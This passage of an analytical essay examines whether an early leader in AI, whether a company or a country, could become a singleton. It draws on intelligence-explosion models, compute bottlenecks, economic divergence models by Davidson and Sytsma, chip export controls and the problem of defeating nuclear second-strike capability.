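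Now suppose each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and so on, so the model predicts infinite efficiency 8 months from the start. Real software would hit some physical limit first, but perhaps only after improving enormously.

The difference depends on one number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Software here includes everything except hardware, which the calculation holds fixed. A gain in the quality of the AI's thinking counts as a doubling if it is worth as much as a doubling in efficiency. Each new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so the new doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

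At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, and at r = 0.7, about 1.35 times as long.

The leader now has a rival with the same hardware. Neither learns anything from the other, and the leader automates its research three months earlier. For both, the first doubling after automation takes one month. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is than the rival's.

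| Months since the leader automated | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 times | 8 times | 11 times |
| 6 | 2.6 times | 8 times | 55 times |
| 8 | 2.1 times | 8 times | about 2,100 times |

In every column the rival reaches each level three months after the leader. At r = 1.2 the leader progresses more in each three months than in the previous three, so the same lag becomes a very large gap between their levels. At r = 0.7 the leader progresses less in each period, and its head start gradually stops mattering.

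The vast gap would be temporary, though. At r = 1.2, the leader's doublings all fit within about nine months, after which it would hit the limit of its hardware. The rival would hit the same limit three months later. To form a singleton, the leader would have to use those few months to do something the rival could not undo, such as taking away the rival's data centres.

Unequal hardware would have a longer-lasting effect. If the rival had half as much hardware, each doubling of its software efficiency would take twice as long, and at r = 1.2 the lag would grow from three months to about a year by the time the rival finished. At r = 0.7 there would be no explosion, but the rival's software would settle at about a fifth of the leader's efficiency. If the two do not share their discoveries, extra hardware matters whether or not there is an explosion, while a head start matters most when there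 is one.

### Estimates of r and the bottleneck objection

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for a type of logic problem. These estimates are very uncertain. For example, the range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements that these studies missed, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at about 1 to 4.

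However, the hardware researchers used for experiments was also growing quickly in the years these studies covered, and much of the progress might stop without that growth. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range that allows either a fizzle or an explosion.

Experiments use a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of released models. A million AI researchers would be much less useful if most of them were waiting for chips.

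*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, estimates r from recent growth rates. It assumes that software efficiency grows about threefold a year, computing power for research about 3.7-fold and the number of researchers about 2.3-fold, and it attributes two-thirds of the effect of research effort to computing power. Those figures give an r of just under 1. If computing power stops growing, extra researchers supply only the remaining third of the effect, so the effective r falls to about 0.3. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take more than four times as long as the last, and the acceleration would end almost immediately.

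The calculation assumes that the two-thirds share stays the same however many researchers there are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power, but different methods gave conflicting results.

Developers have some ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that algorithms improve differently at different scales, small experiments will often give misleading results.

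Training time is another obstacle, because a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer whose algorithms become 30 times more efficient could cut its next training run to a third of the length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If so, training time would be more likely to delay an intelligence explosion than to prevent one.

A speed-up may also affect only part of the work. If training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and Shetty, in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), expect agents to do well where testing ideas takes few resources, such as finding better ways to prompt a model. Pre-training is harder for them, because it takes many resources to tell whether a change will work at full scale. Quick early progress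 by agents might therefore mean only that they had found the easy improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by asking how much each new model would have to help researchers for the feedback to sustain itself. One extra point on Epoch's index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If software efficiency grows in proportion to research effort (r = 1), as they assumed, progress accelerates without outside help only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15%.

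The actual figure is estimated at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and by the end of that period Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%. But if r were 2, the threshold would drop below 8% and the feedback would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the benefit per point is rising, so the result describes the past two years better than the next two.

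### One breakthrough or many?

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few deep insights into how intelligence works and build a system that could rewrite itself, perhaps passing all human ability within weeks or even hours. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. He took this as a sign that a modest improvement in design can produce an enormous improvement in ability.

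Hanson thought that useful ability comes mostly from many separate innovations and pieces of knowledge, which no project could produce alone. In his view, people outdid chimpanzees because they could pass on what they learned, so knowledge accumulated over generations. An AI project would likewise have to buy, copy and sell improvements like any other business, and so would its rivals.

The history of language models gives some support to both views. A fairly simple general method, applied at enormous scale, beat decades of hand-written rules, as Yudkowsky might have expected. But the models learned from the accumulated writing of millions of people, they needed very expensive data centres, and several companies produced similar ones within months of each other. Someone with a clever idea and a few computers now seems very unlikely to overtake everybody in secret. A large company whose AI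 improves itself is a different case, because it already has the data and the chips.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the world. He therefore expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also thought the chimpanzee comparison was misleading because evolution did not select for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies work hard on whatever is most useful.

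Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, which is gradual only in a relative sense. The important claim is that others will have warning and time to invest. Many people concluded that no project would get a decisive strategic advantage. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarised their expectation that other projects would always be only slightly behind the leader, and would trade with it, steal from it and form coalitions against it.

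Kokotajlo disagreed because he thought a short lead would matter more in a fast-moving world. He had in mind something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If a 30-year lead at ordinary rates of technological progress has sometimes been enough for one power to conquer another, a lead of about four months to three years could be enough in such a world. He added that the leader could lengthen its lead by keeping its innovations to itself instead of selling them.

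In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. His general point, that the value of a lead depends on the speed of progress as well as the lead's length, does not seem to rely on the flawed argument, and it agrees with the table above.

The argument depends on whether copying speeds up along with invention. If everybody has good AI, followers can use it to reverse-engineer the leader's products, so the lead in months should shrink. If only the leader has such AI, everybody else has to copy at human speed, and what they copy may be obsolete by the time they finish. A company whose researchers are nearly all AI systems would also have few employees for a spy to bribe. Followers who start close behind are therefore in a much stronger position than those who start a year or two back.

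### Who has led so far, and for how long?

No company has held a long lead recently. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Since then OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic have all held first place, usually for weeks or a few months. In early September 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on the index of Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models, and by the end of the month a newer Anthropic model had passed both.

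The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, are also not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in late 2024 and about three months on average by October 2025. It also found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

These figures are evidence against a natural monopoly, at least so far. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a three-month head start produced a 2,100-fold gap in the table. They also compare only released models, and a developer may have a better one that it uses only internally.

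Cunningham and colleagues collected several of the developers' own measures, which suggest that AI is doing more of the research. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

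In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, according to ratings by its own models, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But it found no sustained doubling of its overall pace. This fits the bottleneck objection quite well, since an AI could take over a quarter of the work without speeding up the slowest parts. In *When AI builds itself*, published that June, Anthropic said that AI able to design its own successor without help was "not inevitable", but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

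The steady pace does not show that the feedback is weak, however. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. AI development could enter this state before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few patients. Progress can also be fast when the number is below 1, if researchers are very productive.

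In comments published by METR (2026), Cunningham and one of his co-authors thought that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave 8%.

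### How followers catch up

Leads have been short partly because knowledge about AI spreads easily. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Even when a company keeps its methods secret, its released models show rivals what is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its parameters and much of the training method.

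Followers can also learn from an existing model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. In 2023 a group at Stanford trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600, and the result behaved rather like the OpenAI model. Later tests showed that such cheap imitations copied the stronger model's style much better than its knowledge.

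Distillation has become a more serious problem for the leaders since then. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation requires another model to learn from, so it helps a follower get close to the leader but not get ahead.

Theft could close the gap completely. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted it on a public forum about a week later. A 2024 RAND report on protecting model parameters listed 38 ways of attacking them and concluded that defending them against the most capable states would take years of work. But a thief gets only one generation of AI and still needs the expertise to build the next.

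Employees fairly often take that expertise to other companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta hired several leading OpenAI researchers in 2025 with extremely large pay offers. California courts generally do not enforce contracts that forbid people from working for a competitor, which helps companies there learn from each other. This movement of staff would matter less once AI did most of the research.

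### How a leader could pull away

A leader could stop rivals from distilling its best model by keeping the model to itself. Rivals may not even know that it exists. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the general public, because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic did this for safety reasons, but a company trying to pull far ahead of its rivals would restrict access in much the same way.

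Withholding a model costs money, though, and AI companies need customers and investors to pay for the next data centre. A company could bear the cost most easily during an intelligence explosion, when a few months of secrecy might be enough and it could sell an older model in the meantime. Amodei wrote in 2025 that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

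A leader could also try to buy up the computing power, but this is difficult while the supply is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3 times a year. A company that owned 20% of it and then stopped buying would own about 6% a year later. A leader would have to keep outspending several of the richest companies, and chipmakers would rather have many customers than one.

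An intelligence explosion at r = 1.2 would take less than a year, which is too short to build many data centres. The chips each operator had when the explosion began would matter much more than its ability to buy others. If a government had already merged its AI companies into one project, as some people recommend for security reasons, that project would start with all of their chips and have fewer close rivals.

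## Could an early leader outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that pulled ahead in AI would at first lead its rivals mainly in software. To dominate them, it would also need factories, energy and raw materials. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought describes how it could get these without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule. Its economy would grow so much faster than everyone else's that it would eventually produce more than 99% of world output.

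### Why accelerating growth magnifies a lead

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both keep growing at the same rate, America's will still be about eight times as large in a century. If all countries grow at the same rate, their shares of world output stay the same, however fast they grow.

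A lead widens if larger economies grow faster in percentage terms. Davidson thinks this could happen once AI and robots can do all physical and mental work. Today a company can spend its profits on more machines, but the number of workers is limited. If machines could do every job, the economy could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. This alone would make growth fast but steady, since twice as many robots in twice as many factories make twice as much. Growth would accelerate if the larger economy also did more research and kept improving its technology.

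Davidson represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.001 and two blocs that neither trade nor copy each other start with outputs of 60 and 40, the larger initially grows at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%.

| Year | Output of larger bloc | Output of smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
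|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By year 16.5 the smaller bloc has almost tripled its output, so its people could be far richer than before, but it produces only 2% of the total.

The equation predicts infinite output for the larger bloc shortly afterwards, so it must stop applying before then, and the larger bloc's final lead depends on when it does. The smaller bloc always reaches a given level of output a little over eight years after the larger one. If neither could grow faster than 10% a year, the larger bloc would end up with about 2.3 times the output of the smaller, or about 12 times if the ceiling were 30%.

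A bloc with a narrow initial lead must grow much faster to reach 90% of world output. If it starts with 60%, it reaches 90% when its output is doubling about every six months, but if it starts with 51%, it does so only when its output is doubling every 18 days. Davidson thinks machines and infrastructure might eventually double within weeks, but this is a guess about the limits of technology.

### Has growth ever accelerated like this?

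For most of history, an early leader apparently did outgrow the rest of the world. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer found that the world's population had grown faster the larger it was, as one would expect if more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. He also used something close to a natural experiment, the separation of Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania by rising seas at the end of the ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia.

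This is good evidence that isolated blocs diverge according to their size, and the history of the conquistadors shows how much such a gap can matter. But the gap took about ten thousand years to develop, and the mechanism later broke down because people had fewer children once they became richer, so more output no longer meant more people. Davidson argues that robots would restore the link.

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. One reason for doubt is that American output per person has grown at about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, despite the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that information technology was starting to accelerate growth and found none in most of his tests. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics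 of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. His estimate covers AI that takes over a small share of tasks, so it has little bearing on machines that could do every job.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones give a more general reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If an economy needs many different tasks, its growth depends on the ones that are hardest to improve. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of all work for free but people still had to do the rest. If everyone moved to the remaining tenth, output could rise as much as tenfold, but then it would stop rising. Davidson avoids this limit by assuming that machines can do every task. Even then, opening a mine or testing a drug takes time, and nobody knows how much of this delay better technology could remove.

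### Trade and foreign suppliers

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. Trade lets one country benefit from another's machines and discoveries, so he treats countries that trade freely as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries kept trading freely with each other, with starting outputs of 25 and 75 in the equation above, it would produce less than 5% of world output after 12 years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others by refusing to trade with them.

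Davidson finds it plausible that AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The American share is already about a quarter, so it cannot rise eightfold, but the figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises from 1:3 to 8:3.) The precedent is weak because Britain started with a tiny share, which is much easier to multiply than a large one, and never came near half. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share grew from about 1% in 1500 to about 9% in 1870.

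The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. They could try to outgrow everyone else as a bloc, but the result would be a very rich alliance, not a singleton, because its members would still have separate governments, any of which could leave.

The next difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced AI chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and if the United States tried to replace its foreign suppliers, it would first have to rediscover what they know. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would return to its previous output within about 19 months. Because the leader could survive without trade, it could also demand trade terms that let it keep pulling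 ahead. He thinks trade is more likely to decline gradually than to end suddenly.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that everyone suffers equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the others' fell only from 40 to 27, the leader would become the smaller bloc, and accelerating growth would then favour the others. A country whose lead depends on the most complicated supply chain in the world has more to lose than one that makes simpler things. Davidson also points out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead.

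### Could a leader keep its technology to itself?

A country that is behind can copy what others have invented, which is usually cheaper than inventing it. Copying is a large part of why Japan grew at 9 or 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and why China grew nearly as fast for three decades after 1978. Davidson finds this objection the most convincing of the four.

Catching up has been slow, and not every country has managed it. In *Divergence, Big Time* (1997), Lant Pritchett calculated that the gap in income per person between the richest and poorest countries grew about fivefold between 1870 and 1990. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies to 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. Newer technologies spread faster,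 though, and since the mid-1990s poorer countries have on average been slowly catching up. When the leader was growing at 2% a year, a delay of decades made little difference to its steady lead. If the leader grew at 30% a year, even a ten-year delay would leave the follower about twentyfold behind.

Attempts to keep technology secret have often failed. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, sailed to America in 1789 and built the machines there from memory. Sytsma cites Britain's failure as an example of technology spreading despite active efforts to stop it.

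Davidson doubts that an AI leader would do better, mainly because its own companies would want to sell AI services abroad. An American AI could tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Both sides would profit, since the Americans would have abundant intelligence while most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. But the robots would then be in Germany and would build the next generation there. Banning such sales would cost American companies a lot of money and might send their customers to China. It would also deliberately make friendly democracies poorer, which many Americans would dislike.

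He thinks a government might make the effort anyway if a small group had seized power, or if a bloc of allies wanted to shut out authoritarian countries for reasons of security or ideology.

Kokotajlo disagrees with Davidson about how much would leak. He thinks foreign companies without comparable AI would copy too slowly to keep up with a leader in an intelligence explosion. He also expects leaks to become rarer, because AI systems in a data centre would be much easier to stop from leaking than an industry full of people.

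Davidson answered that foreign companies would have AI too, and that companies copying a technology have more clues than those inventing it. But he conceded that a six-month gap during an intelligence explosion might be too large to close, since the leader's advantage could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times as fast. He expects software improvement to run out eventually, and the followers' AI to then become nearly as good as the leader's. If rebuilding the physical economy still took years, the followers would have time to catch up. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast factories can multiply.

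Suppose the leader starts with 25 of the world's 100 units of useful capital (factories, robots and power stations), and everyone else's capital stays the same for six months. If the leader's capital doubles every year, it will have about 35 units at the end, and the others will have 75. If it doubles every three months, the leader will have 100 and can do without trade. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about one year immediately after AGI, while Kokotajlo thinks it could soon be much shorter.

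Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether a leading country's production abroad protects the countries where it takes place. Davidson points out that Germany could tax an American robot factory on its territory. Kokotajlo replies that European colonisers also built railways, mines and plantations on other people's land.

### What chip controls had achieved by late 2026

American controls on exports of AI chips to China are probably the best test of whether a leading country can keep its technology from other countries. The United States introduced them in 2022 and tightened them in 2023 to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through foreign affiliates. Many of the companies then rented computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

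*America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, in Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think-tank, that by late 2026 rented foreign computing supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. On that estimate, more than 40% of the supply came through gaps in America's chip controls.

The controls did restrict China's hardware. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the chips Huawei makes provide only about one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's. But Chinese models were only about six months behind American ones, partly because Chinese developers smuggled and rented chips and trained their models on the answers of American ones.

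American companies also behaved much as Davidson expects. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions set in January, including a 25% tariff and a cap on sales at half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The Chinese government was less eager for these sales because it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

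On 16 November 2026 the American government required licences for large rentals to Chinese customers at overseas data centres. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said its model training would slow down.

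Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that with strict enforcement, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would rise from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it could be between 5 and 17, depending on how quickly China learns to make its own chips. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, although Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts the country at least ten years behind in making the best ones.

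So the controls can probably give a would-be leader a few years, and how much that helps depends on what happens in that time. At r = 1.2, the leader's software explosion took about nine months. A rival with a sixth of the hardware would need four and a half years for the same explosion, and one with a twelfth would need nine. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the rival's hardware never grows and that it learns nothing from the leader. Strict controls might matter enormously if AI took over its own research around 2028, but by the late 2030s China would probably have its own chips.

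### Would the winners split again?

Davidson's last objection is that excluding others from trade sets a precedent. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the economy, any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until only two were left. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind.

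Davidson thinks they might do it anyway. Coup plotters also set a precedent that others may use against them, but this does not always stop them. The winners might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that gave them no reason to split again, or they might use AI to make promises they could not break. If the winner were a single country, its government could prevent half of its economy from leaving.

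The last of these replies matters most for a singleton. A government that can stop its regions from breaking away has solved the internal problem that broke up many empires. An alliance united by belief in democracy could still break up, since beliefs change and its members remain sovereign. For the alliance to become a singleton, its members would have to accept a common authority that could stop them from leaving.

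### Sytsma's model of two economies

Sytsma's February 2026 RAND report combines diffusion and self-reinforcing growth in one model. The leader starts with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware, and these advantages shrink or grow depending on how they interact.

If both sides have plenty of hardware, two equations decide the outcome:

- yearly change in the technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap
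- yearly change in the deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

Deployment means how widely each economy uses its AI. In the model, *d* is always negative because the leader's market fills up and the follower learns to use the technology too. Copying tends to make *a* negative as well, but AI that speeds up AI research can make it positive. The leader also learns from using its AI (*b*), and better AI encourages wider use (*c*). If *a* is negative, the gaps close when *a* × *d* is larger than *b* × *c*. In Sytsma's example of a "scaling wall", *a* and *d* are both −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The lead disappears because *a* × *d* is 0.0625 and *b* × *c* is only 0.005. In a "development flywheel", *a* and *d* are both −0.2, and *b* and *c* are both 0.9. Copying is still fairly quick, but the lead grows without limit because *b* × *c* is 0.81 and *a* × *d* is only 0.04.

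A shortage of hardware slows the leader, since it cannot use more AI than its chips can run. But a richer leader can buy more chips. If it reinvests enough of its extra income, and learns enough from the extra use, the shortage protects its lead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's annual growth rate to be about 26 percentage points higher. The table shows how often this happened, by the length of the leader's head start and how quickly investment followed productivity.

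| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The remaining runs diverged, but usually very slowly. After 20 years the leader in these runs was on average only about 30% richer.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew a, the technology feedback, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so better AI widened the technology gap by itself in about five runs out of eight. He obtained the upper limit by assuming that AI makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after others have copied it. There is little evidence for the last two assumptions. He also drew b and c from 0 to 1, and says there is no precedent from which to estimate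 them.

A positive technology feedback was clearly the most important assumption. It was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. About 2,500 runs should have had this feedback, so roughly three in four of them ended in extreme dominance, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Of those others, reinvestment in hardware produced 80 cases and the development flywheel only two. Dominance was therefore rare without an intelligence explosion. It also took longer. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with the feedback and 14.5 years without it.

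He also tested whether a follower could stop the leader once the leader was five times as rich. A strong attempt to restrict the leader's chips and slow its research prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one. A weak attempt worked in 30% and 3% of cases, respectively. It's hard to see how a country with a fifth of its rival's income would manage the strong version, unless it controlled something the rival could not replace.

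The model leaves out alliances, third countries and military power. Sytsma says that it traces income gaps, and leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political control. Most states already have economies less than a hundredth the size of America's and are still independent. North Korea's economy is perhaps a thousandth the size, but the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

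### Taking resources from space

An economic lead might also end by itself. If technology has an ultimate limit, the leader will reach it first and everyone else will eventually catch up. Each party's output would then depend on how much land, energy and minerals it owns.

Davidson suggests that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Most of these are in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country has 30% of the Earth's resources, and a temporary lead in technology gives it 90% of world output. Once other countries caught up, its share would fall back to about 30%. But if it had taken 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it would keep about 90% of output for good, because the Earth's resources would be negligible by comparison.

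This would make a temporary lead permanent, but it might not create a lead. A country with 60% of world output might be able to take only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw the stakes and raced to claim their own. The leader would take a larger share only if arriving first let it keep the others out, and Davidson leaves open whether it would. The United States already has a large head start in reaching space, since the American company SpaceX has launched well over half of all satellite mass in recent years. But the country would need self-replicating factories in space to collect a significant part of the Sun's energy, and nobody has built one even on Earth.

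The law is a weak obstacle to a country that wants to use resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory there, but a 2015 American law lets citizens own the minerals they extract. A country that produced 90% of the world's output could probably ignore objections from other countries.

### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single AI company could outgrow everyone else. A company has an advantage over a country in that it has no competing companies inside it, so it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals.

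An early leader would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate AI research before its competitors, use the lead to attract investment and buy most available chips, and then lobby to keep regulators away. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking, but it would still need machines to act on that thinking. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy much of it.

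The company would therefore have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth of machines and its monopoly lasted another nine months, their total value would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion and overtake the rest of the world. At Davidson's original estimate of one doubling a year, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. A competitor would almost certainly have appeared by then. Davidson concluded that the company could plausibly succeed but was unlikely to.

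He later revised this in the company's favour. His estimate had assumed AI that has only just matched human ability, but he now thinks the relevant AI is the much better kind that would exist after a software intelligence explosion. Such AI might design factories that double far more quickly. The argument now depends on both a large software explosion and an extremely fast industrial one, which nobody has shown to be possible.

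The company would also have to avoid government intervention. A company about to own most of the world's factories could soon make most of the world's weapons, so its home government would have strong reasons to tax it, break it up or take it over. The company would be vulnerable because its data centres need electricity and its factories stand on some government's territory. It could resist only if its home government already depended too heavily on the company's AI to act against it.

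## Could a technological leader disarm its nuclear-armed rivals?

A country that produced 99% of the world's output would still have to be careful with any rival that could destroy its cities. Such a rival would threaten the leader's supremacy, so the world would not be a singleton. To form one, the leader would need to take away other states' nuclear weapons or make them harmless.

A nuclear-armed state's main protection against conquest is its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained to 80,000 Hours why this limits even much richer states. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and America's conventional forces are far stronger. But when an issue matters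 enough to Russia, Russia can take steps that make nuclear war more likely, and the United States must then decide whether the issue is worth the risk. The advantage goes to the side that cares more and will run the greater risk, even if it is much weaker.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States armed Ukraine and cut Russia off from much of the Western financial system. But President Biden refused to send troops, saying that fighting Russia directly would mean a third world war. Russia would have far more at stake if it were ordered to submit to a world government than it does in Ukraine. It might join a singleton by consent, but nobody could force it to join while it could still retaliate.

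### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Winter-Levy and Lalwani list three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy the whole arsenal before anyone launched it, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the command and communications networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could intercept the missiles that survived. An attacker would probably try all three at once.

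Destroying a rival's whole arsenal is hard because the attacker has to succeed against every target. If each attempt independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all of 10 submarines is about 90%, and the chance of destroying all of 100 lorry-mounted missile launchers is about 37%.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 submarines | All of 100 mobile launchers | All 110 targets |
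|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

A surviving launcher might fire one missile, but Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, the attacker would run a 10% risk of leaving at least one that could destroy most of the attacker's large cities.

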